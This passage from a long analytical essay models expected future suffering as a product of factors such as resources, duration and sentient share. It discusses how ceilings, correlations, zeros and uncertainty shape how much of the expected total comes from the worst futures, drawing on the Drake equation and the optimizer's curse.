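Moorhouse and MacAskill also provide a simple model in which every factor has a ceiling. To study how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, they treat the future's value as a product of several factors that a society could get right or wrong, such as how it treats digital beings. In the simple model, each factor is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

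With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures have at least half the 99.9th-percentile value, although the average factor is 0.5. One low score can ruin a future that scores well on every other factor. In one example, six scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. That is a serious gap in a model of value, but the same mathematics suits suffering, because the amount of suffering can't be negative. If each factor is a fraction of its own maximum, the product is total suffering as a fraction of the worst possible total.

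In this version, the worst 1 percent of futures contribute about 12 percent of expected suffering. To see why, take minus the natural logarithm of each factor. *On Risk-Sensitive Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) shows that this turns a uniform factor into an exponentially distributed quantity, and that a sum of such quantities follows an Erlang distribution. For five factors, the probability that the sum is below t is

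G(t) = 1 − e^(−t) × (1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24)

The worst futures are those with the smallest sums. Since G(1.28) = 0.01, the worst 1% of futures have sums of at most 1.28, and so products of at least e^(−1.28), or 0.28. To find how much these futures contribute to the mean, we weight each one by its size, e^(−t). The weighted curve has the same shape as the original but half the width, so the worst 1% contribute G(2 × 1.28), or 11.7%, of the mean.

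A lognormal with the same average logarithm and the same spread (σ = 2.24) gives 46 percent instead. Exactly half of its mean comes from outcomes above 1, which are impossible. The true density, which *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) gives as (−ln x)^4/24 for five factors, falls to zero as x approaches 1.

Both this model and the five-factor lognormal multiply five independent factors, yet their tail shares are 12 percent and 99.8 percent. What differs is how far each factor can rise above its typical value. A uniform factor has a median of half its maximum, so it can only double. Using more factors leaves more room above the typical product:

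| Number of uniform factors | Mean as a fraction of the maximum | Share from the worst 1 percent | Share under the matching lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 12% | 46% |
| 10 | about 1/1,000 | 32% | 80% |
| 20 | about 1/1,000,000 | 71% | 98% |

The number of factors also matters in a dispute in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. One commenter argues that if value depends on many factors, fixing a few still leaves the future far from ideal. MacAskill replies that this may be true for 100 factors but not for five.

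A uniform distribution poorly describes the factors in S with the widest ranges. If R were equally likely to take any value up to all the reachable starlight, a civilization would have a 90 percent chance of controlling at least a tenth of it. The uniform model might suit a narrower factor, such as the fraction of time that minds spend suffering. It shows that multiplication alone doesn't make the worst futures dominate, though they may still dominate in reality.

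### Factors that move together

The spread of a product also depends on whether its factors tend to rise and fall together. Correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if two factors tend to be high in the same futures, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. For logarithms, the squared spread of the total is

σ² = (sum of the squared spreads) + 2 × (sum of ρσ₁σ₂ over all pairs)

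Five factors form ten pairs. If each factor has a spread of one order of magnitude and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the product's squared spread is 5 + 20ρ. The table assumes that the product is lognormal.

| Correlation of each pair | Total spread in orders of magnitude | Mean as a multiple of the median | Share from the worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 14 | 49% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 570,000 | 99.8% |
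| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5 × 10^12 | over 99.99% |

Shared causes can make the factors positively correlated. If those in power ignore suffering, f, d and i could all be higher. A regime strong enough to claim many star systems might also be hard to overthrow, which would correlate R with T.

Negative correlations often arise when something is in fixed supply. If a civilization runs on a known stock of fuel, R × T is constant, so those two factors add nothing to the spread of S. If the other three are independent, the total spread is 1.7 orders of magnitude and the mean is about 2,800 times the median. A civilization that runs on starlight doesn't face this trade-off, because using the light doesn't make stars burn out sooner. Density and intensity could also trade off, if hardware can either stack units of pain or spread them out, as Knutsson suggested. For wild animals, the trade-off is between R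 and f, because a civilization that collects more starlight without settling more living planets has a larger R but a smaller f.

An average correlation as low as −0.2 seems unlikely. It is close to −0.25, the lowest possible value for five factors with equal spreads and equal correlations, since anything lower would make the total squared spread negative. Nearly every pair of factors would have to trade off, whereas a single shared cause can raise three factors together. Fixed supplies therefore seem unlikely to reduce the total spread to one order of magnitude.

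When factors have ceilings, correlation between them can raise the mean of their product and reduce the tail share. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the case where the five uniform factors are always equal, as they might be if one decision-maker controlled everything. The mean of the product rises from 1/32 to 1/6, although each factor's average stays the same. He infers that one decision-maker could be better in expectation even if it did somewhat worse on each factor, but he urges caution because of the "terrible track record" of centralized power.

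In a model of suffering, the same change raises expected suffering more than fivefold. The share of expected suffering that comes from the worst 1 percent of futures falls from 12 percent to 6 percent, because severe futures have become common. The spread of the logarithm of suffering rises from 2.24 to 5, but most of the extra spread is among futures with very little suffering.

### Factors that might be zero

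Some futures may contain no suffering, which a lognormal distribution rules out. Allowing for them can reduce expected suffering while concentrating more of it in the worst futures. Suppose each of five factors has an independent 20 percent chance of being zero, and that when none is zero, the product is lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude. Only 33 percent of futures then contain any suffering, so the median is zero and the mean is a third of what it would be without the zeros. The worst 1 percent of futures contribute 67 percent of the mean, up from 49 percent without the zeros, because they are now the worst 3 percent of the futures with any suffering.

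If one factor is zero, the product is zero, whatever the other factors are. If computers can't feel, digital workers won't suffer, however many there are and however badly their owners treat them. If computers can feel but developers find a way to build minds that never suffer, d is zero for those workers and the size of f doesn't matter.

This also affects how to divide effort between factors. MacAskill notes that a fixed total improvement raises a product of equal factors most when it is spread evenly. But a fixed total reduction lowers the product most when it all goes to one factor. Suppose five factors are each 0.5 and we can remove 0.5 in total. Taking 0.1 from each leaves a product of about 0.01, while taking it all from one factor leaves zero. In practice, some factors are easier to change than others.

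Reducing one factor to nearly zero may not keep total suffering from growing. If a law against building digital workers that can feel were 99.9999 percent effective, it would reduce their share of power by six orders of magnitude. But a civilization that spread from the Solar System to the whole galaxy would gain about eleven orders of magnitude in R, so the total could still rise by a factor of about 100,000.

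### Several routes to suffering

Suffering can arise in several ways, and removing one factor may stop only one of them. A ban on digital workers that can feel does nothing for wild animals on other planets. It is therefore more accurate to write total suffering as a sum of products, one for each route:

S = R × T × (f₁d₁i₁ + f₂d₂i₂ + f₃d₃i₃ + …)

Route 1 might be wild animals, route 2 digital workers and route 3 the victims of deliberate cruelty. If the routes last for different lengths of time, each needs its own T. The original formula still holds if it uses averages over all the minds, but the total is zero only if every route contributes zero. For example, if each of four routes has an independent 50 percent chance of contributing nothing, the chance of no suffering is about 6 percent.

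Adding routes can also reduce the worst futures' share of expected suffering. In the earlier example, a future had a 1 percent chance of containing 1,000 units of suffering and otherwise contained one unit, so the worst 1 percent of futures contributed 91 percent of the expected total. With four independent routes like this, nearly 4 percent of futures include at least one disaster, and the worst 1 percent contribute only 24 percent. If one cause, such as a cruel regime, triggers all four disasters together, the worst 1 percent again contribute 91 percent.

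However, extra routes can't remove a power-law tail. If one route has a power-law tail that is heavier than the tails of the others, the total's tail has the same exponent, because for very large x, the chance that the total exceeds x is almost the same as the chance that this route alone does. If that route has an infinite mean, so does the total.

Any list of routes may leave out some that nobody has thought of, as the Center for Reducing Suffering warns. No route can contribute a negative amount of suffering, so leaving one out can only make the estimate too low.

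## Do the tails describe the world or the modeler's uncertainty?

Adding a route that everyone had overlooked raises the estimate of S, and widening the range for a factor also changes it, but neither changes the future. A heavy tail may therefore reflect how events could turn out or only how little the modeler knows, and the model multiplies the factors the same way in both cases.

### A lottery and a sealed box

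A lottery sells 100 tickets, of which 99 pay $1 and one pays $10,000. The average payout is $100.99, and the best 1 percent of outcomes account for 99 percent of it. A stranger also filled a sealed box last year with either $1 or $10,000, and from what you know about the stranger, you give the larger sum a 1 percent chance. Your probability distribution for the box is the same as for a ticket, with the same mean and tail share.

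If you bought one ticket in each of a thousand such lotteries, you would win the large prize about ten times, but if you opened the box a thousand times, you would find the same sum every time. An X-ray could show you today what the box holds, while no study of a fair lottery can tell you which ticket will win. Engineers call the ticket's uncertainty aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance and would remain even if we knew how the world works, and the box's uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance and better knowledge would remove it.

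Uncertainty about a single event can change from chance to ignorance. In Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes flipping a coin, peeking at it and covering it up. Before the flip, whether it will land heads is a matter of chance. Afterward, the only uncertainty is the onlookers' ignorance of the result, yet most of them still say the probability of heads is 50 percent.

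Many questions involve both kinds. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a sensor that raises false alarms. Experiments can show how often it does so, but the timing of the next false alarm stays random. The same is true of T, the duration of a bad state. We don't know the rate at which such states end, and even if we did, the date when one ends would still be random.

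For the duration T, we can measure the two parts separately. If the ending rate is known and constant, the spread of the duration is about 0.56 orders of magnitude, whatever the rate is. The person described earlier who doubts lock-in gives a 1 percent chance to a rate of one in a billion per year and a 99 percent chance to one in a thousand. For her, the longest 1 percent of durations account for more than 99.9 percent of the expected duration. If she learned the true rate, that share would drop to 5.6 percent, whichever rate it was. But the expected duration would become either a thousand years or a billion, so she could end up far more worried even though the tail had shrunk.

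### The Drake equation with distributions

The closest well-studied parallel to S is the Drake equation, where people have argued for years about what a wide distribution means. Besides resampling published estimates, Sandberg and colleagues built a version from their own view of the science:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
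| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life arises | calculated from a lognormal rate with a spread of 50 orders of magnitude |
| Fraction of those with intelligent life | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Every range except the one for life is log-uniform, so each order of magnitude within it is equally likely. The product, N, is the expected number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Its mean is 27 million, but its median is 0.32. There is a 52 percent probability that N is below 1, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. There is a 38 percent probability that it is below 10^-10, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe. They call the result "a statement about our state of knowledge",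 not a measurement.

Chance accounts for almost none of this spread. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, distinguish beliefs about the mean number of civilizations, N, from the actual number, which fluctuates around that mean. If civilizations arise and vanish independently and N is 100, the actual number will be between roughly 80 and 120 about 95 percent of the time. That range spans less than a fifth of an order of magnitude, whereas beliefs about N span more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

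The two layers are easier to see in the model that Spahn and Teufl (2026) built in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* to ask whether we should have received a signal by now. Each habitable planet moves at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a space age. Using one set of rates, based partly on Earth's history, they calculate a 23 percent chance that a signal from within 500 light-years would have arrived during the 65 years in which we could have noticed it. This probability reflects the randomness in the model, since the rates are held fixed. Spahn and Teufl then vary the rates over ranges they admit are arbitrary. For example, lowering two of the extinction probabilities from 10 to 1 percent raises their upper bound on the chance of contact from 27 to 100 percent. That variation reflects our ignorance of the true rates.

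### How much one parameter can do

The main objection to Sandberg and colleagues' result is that one oddly modeled parameter, the fraction of planets with life, drives it. They modeled it differently from the other parameters, starting with a rate, the number of times life begins on a habitable planet during the available time, and converting it to a fraction with the formula 1 − e^(−rate). The median rate is 1, but the spread is so wide that the fraction is below 1 percent or above 99 percent in about 98 percent of draws.

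Two groups that rebuilt the model also single out this parameter. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, trace most of the tail of tiny values to it, and Lumina, a company that makes modeling software, finds its range implausibly large. If we give life the same range as intelligence, 0.001 to 1, the smallest possible N is 10^-8. The chance that N is below 10^-10 then falls from 38 percent to zero, and the chance that it is below 1 falls from 52 percent to about 26 percent.

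The results also depend on the units of the spread. Both reconstructions put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 48 percent, compared with the original 52 percent, and Baak and Snoek put the chance for the observable universe at 26 percent, compared with the original 38 percent. Lumina examined the original code but didn't find the reason. The difference probably arises because Sandberg and colleagues describe a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, while Lumina's formula uses 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude. With 50 orders, the rest of the model gives about 52 percent for the galaxy and 39 percent for the observable universe, compared with about 48 and 27 percent with 22 orders.

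Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that this parameter alone can produce their result, and they defend its range. Life might begin only in thin films of the right chemicals or throughout whole oceans, so the available volume is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more. The rate per unit of volume is far more uncertain, because nobody knows how large a molecule must form by accident before evolution can start, and the odds fall exponentially with its size. They settle on a total range of 200 orders of magnitude, which is about what a spread of 50 covers. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to claim some knowledge of how life begins. The center of the range matters much less, since raising the median rate ten-billionfold has only a minor effect.

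They also resampled other people's published estimates, a method that doesn't depend on this range, and found that N was below 1 in 30 percent of cases and below 10^-10 in 10 percent. Lumina tried milder assumptions about life, such as fixing the fraction at 16 percent, and still found a 17 to 23 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The claim that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us therefore holds up fairly well. The probability that the whole observable universe is empty depends much more on how one models the origin of life.

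The result also depends on what counts as evidence. Baak and Snoek treat humanity as one observed civilization and discard every version of the model in which even one civilization in the observable universe would have been very unlikely. This cuts the estimated chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26 percent to 2.4 percent. Kipping and Lewis call our existence "a completely useless datum", because only a planet where life succeeded can have observers. The disagreement is purely about how to reason, and it changes the estimate more than tenfold.

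Such a choice can affect a model of suffering just as much. In an earlier example, the sentient share f had a median of 0.001, a spread of one order of magnitude and a ceiling of 1. Its mean was 0.012, and the highest 1 percent of values supplied about 40 percent of that mean. A modeler who felt that nobody understands consciousness might widen the spread to 50 orders of magnitude. Nearly half of all values would then hit the ceiling, the mean would rise to 0.48, and the highest 1 percent of values would supply only 2 percent of it. Expressing more uncertainty would therefore raise expected suffering fortyfold and make extreme values of f look ordinary.

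Kipping and Lewis get two peaks of the same kind from a simpler model. They assume that the fraction of sites with a civilization is r/(1 + r), where r is the rate at which civilizations arise on empty sites divided by the rate at which they die out. If r is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between 10^-10 and 10^10, the fraction is below 1 percent or above 99 percent in 80 percent of cases. Middle values are rare because only about four of the twenty orders of magnitude lead to them, not because of any process in the galaxy.

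### Baumann's world states

Baumann warns in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* that the distribution of total suffering may be very unequal simply because we don't know how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. If there were a 1 percent chance that the universe is a trillion times larger than we think, and suffering grew in proportion, the worst 1 percent of outcomes would account for nearly all expected suffering. But the larger universe would multiply the suffering in every possible civilization by the same factor, so we would learn nothing from this about which kind of civilization to fear.

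He proposes comparing world states instead. A world state describes civilization at one point in time, for example once it has settled into a lasting condition. It covers which values have power, how well the main actors cooperate and how advanced their technology is. For each state, we calculate the expected suffering, averaging over the cosmic unknowns. The tail share then describes the worst 1 percent of states rather than of futures.

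To see what this does, let W be the part of suffering that depends on the world state and U the part that depends on the unknowns, so that

S = W × U

If U is independent of W, the expected suffering in a given state is

E(S | W) = W × E(U)

E(U) is the same number for every state, so it doesn't affect the tail share. Before averaging, the squared spread of S is the squared spread of W plus that of U. After averaging, only the squared spread of W remains.

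The same algebra separates chance from ignorance if W stands for everything that depends on chance and U for everything we could in principle find out. Suppose S is lognormal with a total spread of two orders of magnitude (σ = 4.605), of which chance alone would produce half an order (σ = 1.151). Squared spreads add, so ignorance accounts for √(4 − 0.25), or 1.94 orders. The worst 1 percent of outcomes supply Φ(4.605 − 2.326), or 99 percent, of the expected total. Without the ignorance, the worst 1 percent would supply Φ(1.151 − 2.326), or 12 percent.

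How far the share falls depends on the spread due to chance, and nobody has measured that for future suffering. In each row of the table, the total spread is two orders of magnitude and the share before removing ignorance is 99 percent.

| Spread due to chance, in orders of magnitude | Chance as a fraction of the squared spread | Share from the worst 1 percent without ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 4% |
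| 0.5 | 6% | 12% |
| 1 | 25% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 87% |

Chance can therefore be a minor part of the total uncertainty and still produce a heavy tail by itself.

Averaging over the unknowns and learning their true values give the same tail share, but only learning changes expected suffering. In the half-order example, learning the true value of U would have a 99 percent chance of lowering expected suffering, because the average of U is about 20,000 times its median. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, expected suffering would rise, sometimes enormously.

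Baumann's version works less well when U and W are not independent. The size of the reachable universe matters a great deal to a civilization that spreads between galaxies but not to one that stays on Earth. Suppose a civilization that stays on Earth produces one unit of suffering, and one that spreads is equally likely to produce a million or a billion units, depending on how much it can reach. Averaging over the reachable size gives the second civilization about 500 million units, so expected suffering in the two states differs by almost nine orders of magnitude. This makes it hard to share Baumann's doubt that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders between states. Most of the thirty orders in R come from how far people settle, which depends partly on the technology and values that he includes in the world state.

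The tail share also depends on the date at which the states are described. Baumann mentions the world 100 or 200 years from now as an alternative to a lasting condition. A description of the world in 100 years leaves out the wars and revolutions of later centuries, so the calculation averages over those too, even though they are matters of chance. The earlier the date, the less the states differ in expected suffering and the smaller the tail share tends to be.

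Baumann's proposal removes the cosmic unknowns, but the remaining uncertainty about world states still comes from both chance and ignorance. We don't know which values will win power, partly because later events will decide it and partly because we don't understand societies well enough to see where ours is heading.

### Sorting the factors

Each factor in S mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and so do the mechanisms that can give it a power-law tail. In the table, people's future choices count as chance, since nobody can look them up today.

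| Source of spread | What better knowledge could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, R | How much energy is within reach and whether aliens hold any of it | How far people decide to settle |
| Sentient share, f | Whether computers can feel | How many feeling computers people build |
| Suffering density, d | The least power a mind needs | How much of the time those minds suffer |
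| Intensity, i | How intense an experience can be | Whether anyone causes extreme pain on purpose |
| Duration, T | The rate at which such states end | The date on which this one ends |
| Growth that stops at a random time | The growth rate and the yearly chance of stopping | A power-law tail |
| An unknown ending rate | The true rate | An exponential tail |
| An unknown spread | The true spread | A lognormal tail |
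| Wilkinson's spreading clusters | Whether clusters can keep founding new ones | A power-law tail, if they can |

If we knew more, two of the four mechanisms would no longer produce a power law. The other two still would, but only if exponential growth or the founding of new clusters can continue without limit, and we don't know whether either can.

### Is any of the tail real?

Someone who thinks the tail exists only in the model can point out that many of the widest ranges concern facts that are already fixed. Either computers can feel or they can't, and the laws of physics already determine how much energy is within reach. New evidence can change our distribution for such facts without changing the facts. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, a failed search of a thousand stars raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 to 53 percent, and taking the absence of alien settlers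 as evidence raises it to 99.6 percent. On this view, the claim that the worst 1 percent of futures contain 99 percent of expected suffering describes our uncertainty, just as a heavy-tailed distribution for the money in a sealed box describes our uncertainty about one definite sum.

This argument is convincing for the infinite means that come from an unknown ending rate or an unknown spread, since those depend on beliefs that no evidence could test. But it doesn't cover everything, because some historical processes led from similar beginnings to very different outcomes.

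War provides the best evidence that part of the tail is real. The Second World War's 41 percent share of recorded battle deaths is a fact about the world rather than about anyone's beliefs. In a lognormal distribution, the worst 1 percent of cases can account for a share that large only if the spread is at least 0.9 orders of magnitude. If chance alone made future suffering vary that much, the worst 1 percent of futures would account for at least two-fifths of the expected total, even for someone who knew every fixed fact. The estimate is rough because some of the variation between wars comes from things people could have known in advance, such as how many countries had promised to join.

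Growth and lock-in could make the effects of chance much larger. Growth that stops at a random time has a power-law tail even if we know the growth rate and the stopping rate exactly. Lock-in can make the result of one close struggle last for ages. If a regime has a known 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and a 99 percent chance of lasting a century, the longest 1 percent of outcomes supply more than 99.9 percent of its expected duration. No research could reduce that share, because the odds are already known. But we have seen hundreds of wars and no billion-year regime, so for lock-in, the claim that chance produces a heavy tail is itself an uncertain part of the model.

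Others would reject the question because the future happens only once. We can't rerun it to count how often it goes badly, so any frequency of bad futures is imaginary. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter from a panel's review of methods for assessing earthquake hazards, shows how arbitrary the division between chance and ignorance can be. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events with a certain average frequency, which makes most of the uncertainty chance. Or she can model individual faults whose number, position and stress she doesn't know, which makes much of the same uncertainty ignorance. Both approaches give about the same average hazard. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless we accept that all uncertainty is ignorance, a view it associates with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

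The same thing can happen with a model of a cruel regime. One modeler gives the regime a 1 percent chance of falling each year. Another assumes that the conditions that will bring it down already exist, but nobody can identify them yet. Both models can have the same distribution for T, and we may not be able to tell them apart using anything we can observe today.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen 2009) offers a practical rule for such cases. Uncertainty counts as ignorance if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and as chance otherwise. This keeps the distinction useful for a future that happens only once, but it makes the classification depend on the modeler. Uncertainty about whether computers can feel would count as ignorance for a researcher with a promising test and as chance for one who thinks no test is possible, even though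 the true answer is the same for both.

Where a modeler draws the line between variation in the world and their own uncertainty affects the tail share that remains after averaging, but not expected suffering itself. The average earthquake hazard is likewise unaffected by this choice. Two people can agree on the whole distribution of S and still disagree about whether extreme futures dominate, because they disagree about which unknowns to average away.

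## Does it matter for decisions where the tail comes from?

That disagreement need not affect what either person does. Someone who chooses by expected value treats a probability the same whether it reflects chance or ignorance, so she should pay as much for the sealed box as for the lottery ticket. Likewise, a known 1 percent chance that a cruel regime will last a billion years adds as much to expected suffering as a 1 percent credence (degree of belief) that regimes of its kind always last that long.

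Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, concludes that even a 1 percent credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the more credible models imply. If a model with 99 percent credence predicts one unit of suffering and another with 1 percent predicts a trillion, the expected total is about ten billion units. Chappell makes an exception for cases where other possibilities reverse the stakes and cancel them out, but this can't happen in an estimate of S because an amount of suffering is never negative.

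The small credence still needs a justification. In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes people who defend bold claims about the long-term future by assigning those claims a "nontrivial probability". He has argued that these claims aren't very plausible. One of them is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will later become very low.

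A commenter on Chappell's essay objected that anyone who believes this must be almost certain that humanity will survive each distant century, which also seems overconfident. The commenter withdrew the objection after calculating that a risk of 1 in N in the Nth century would be low enough to make the expected value of the future infinite. But this concedes too much, because if nothing can last longer than a billion years, or ten million centuries, those risks give an average duration of only about 17 centuries. The expected stakes are then enormous only if later centuries contain far more suffering than early ones.

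Some decision rules ignore tiny probabilities, but they usually do so whether the probability comes from chance or from ignorance. For someone who decides by expected value, the source of the tail matters only if it changes the numbers in the calculation or the actions available.

### Ignorance can shrink

When a tail comes from ignorance, we may have the extra option of finding out more before acting, just as a buyer could X-ray the sealed box before paying for it.

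Proof that computers can't feel could lower expected suffering by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a modeler gives a 90 percent probability that computers can feel, the median answer in the survey of experts on digital minds. She sets the sentient share f at 1 percent if they can and 10^-11 if they can't, so her expected f is 0.009. Proof that they can feel would raise this by only a ninth, while proof that they can't would divide it by 900 million. If the other factors stayed the same, expected suffering would change by the same proportion as f.

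Before she does the research, though, the average of the estimates she might reach equals her current one. Research reduces expected suffering only if it leads to better choices. The person who doubts lock-in illustrates how much that could matter. She sees a 1 percent chance that a bad state is durable and lasts a billion years instead of a thousand, so her expected duration is about ten million years.

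She can fund one of two projects. Project A would prevent one unit of suffering in every year that the state lasts, and Project B would prevent 20 million units for certain. Project A prevents only about 10 million units in expectation, so she funds B. If she could first learn which kind of state it is, she would switch to A whenever it was durable:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 20,000,000 = 29.8 million

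The information is worth 9.8 million units, almost half of what Project B achieves. But if B prevented two billion units, she would fund it whatever she learned. The research would then be worth nothing for this decision, even though it would change her estimate of the duration by a factor of at least a hundred.

Now suppose the same 1 percent is a matter of chance, and a power struggle will settle it next year. She cannot learn the result today through research. She could keep her money until the struggle is over. If both projects were still possible then, she would get the same 29.8 million units. But Project A might no longer be possible, because a regime that has secured its power is hard to influence.

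Someone who accepts expected value still has reason to seek information, but only if they can learn it before they have to act. Waiting can reveal the result of a chance event, but studying a question about consciousness that nobody can answer in time is no more useful than studying a fair lottery.

Not knowing which problems are worst is also a reason to do more research before committing to one of them. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's essay on heavy tails, Vinding compares choosing a cause to drawing one of a hundred tickets, hoping to get the longest. The more we rely on speculation, the more likely we are to draw a shorter one. He thinks this is a reason to research priorities broadly and to get more people to help.

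### The optimizer's curse

Ignorance also causes errors in our estimates, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one we have overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

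In a blog post of the same name, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse makes us too optimistic about our choice but doesn't by itself make the choice a bad one. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

This changes when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the rest. The charity with the highest estimate came from the less reliable group 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring that group saved nearly twice as many lives.

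Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which describes what we would have expected without the estimate. If both are normal distributions, the result is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1/(1 + (error spread/prior spread)²)

In the simulation, w is 0.8 for the reliable group and 0.2 for the unreliable one. With this adjustment, choosing the highest estimate did better than either ignoring the unreliable group or choosing only from it.

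Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same mathematics in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He objected to ranking charities by formulas whose inputs are mostly guesses, because such a ranking gives no credit for good evidence. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars would rank above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site avoids this by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. By that rule, the first restaurant would score about 4.0 and the second 4.7.

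With this adjustment, a larger initial estimate can lead to a smaller adjusted estimate. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates an effect of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1 but only about 0.01 when X is 100.

### Adjusting an estimate in orders of magnitude

Karnofsky notes that the method extends to lognormal quantities if we apply it to their logarithms. The mean then needs an extra step, because it depends on the spread as well as the median. Suppose the prior for the suffering that a project would prevent has a spread of one order of magnitude. An estimate puts the effect ten orders above the prior median, with an error of three orders. The weight on the estimate is

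w = 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1

so the new median is one order above the old one. The new squared spread is 0.9, and multiplying this by 1.15 gives the distance from the median to the mean in orders of magnitude, about 1.04. The new mean is therefore about two orders above the prior median, or 109 times. It was already 14 times the prior median before the estimate arrived, so a claim of a ten-billionfold effect raises it less than eightfold. Without a prior, the same estimate and error would put the mean more than 20 orders above the prior median.

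The answer depends heavily on the spread of the prior. The last three columns show orders of magnitude above the prior median.

| Prior spread in orders of magnitude | Weight on the estimate | New median | Mean before the estimate | Mean after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 31% | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 74% | 7.4 | 28.8 | 15.0 |

In the last two rows, the estimate lowers the mean despite being ten orders of magnitude above the median, because a wide prior already gives a lot of weight to extreme effects. So if someone thinks the true effects of projects vary over many orders of magnitude, the adjustment gives them little reason to dismiss large stakes. As titotal notes, a long tail in the true effects weakens the curse, while a long tail in the errors strengthens it.

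Better evidence also reduces the adjustment. Karnofsky puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If nine independent estimates in the first example all gave ten orders, their combined error would be one order instead of three. Their weight would rise to 50 percent, and the new median would be five orders above the old one.

In a comment on the post, Toby Ord doubted that a lognormal prior suits the most extreme cases, but he agreed that estimates need adjusting. He pointed out that this is a criticism of how people calculate expected values, not of maximizing them. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore adjust any estimates that don't already take the prior into account. For example, if you picked your sealed box from a hundred because your rough estimate for it was the highest, you should expect less than that estimate, whereas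 you don't need to adjust the printed odds on a lottery ticket.

In practice, it is hard to find a prior. A former GiveWell analyst argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the necessary data rarely exist and that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." If he were asked for the chance that somebody will build a digital copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he would think of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. He quotes the opposing view of Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that we must turn all our uncertainty into credences to act.

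Anyone who chooses by expected value has to agree with Soares. But nobody has compared an estimate of far-future suffering with what happened, so the prior spread in such a calculation would be a guess. In the table, changing that guess from one order of magnitude to three raises the final mean by about eight orders. The argument for adjusting is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the adjustment should be.

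### Uncertainty can narrow differences between options

Instead of pulling a high estimate down, uncertainty can raise the expected value of an option that looks weak. In *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, Baumann imagines one intervention that would, on our best guess, spare a billion beings from suffering and another that would spare a thousand. The first looks a million times better. But suppose we have 10 percent credence that the second would somehow also spare a billion. Its expected effect is then

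0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,000,900

and the first intervention is only about ten times better. The gap would also be tenfold if the larger number were 10^50 instead of a billion.

Baumann thinks such credences may often be reasonable because we understand so little about cosmology, which beings are conscious, and whether our choices are correlated with those of others. To claim that one intervention is many orders of magnitude better, we would need to be at least 99 percent confident that none of these questions could overturn the conclusion.

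Uncertainty about the first intervention can have the opposite effect, an objection Baumann credits to Max Daniel. If the second intervention is certain to spare a thousand beings, and the first has a 10 percent chance of sparing 10^50, the first is 10^46 times better. Baumann replies that this argument works only if we are certain that the second can't also affect the astronomical number.

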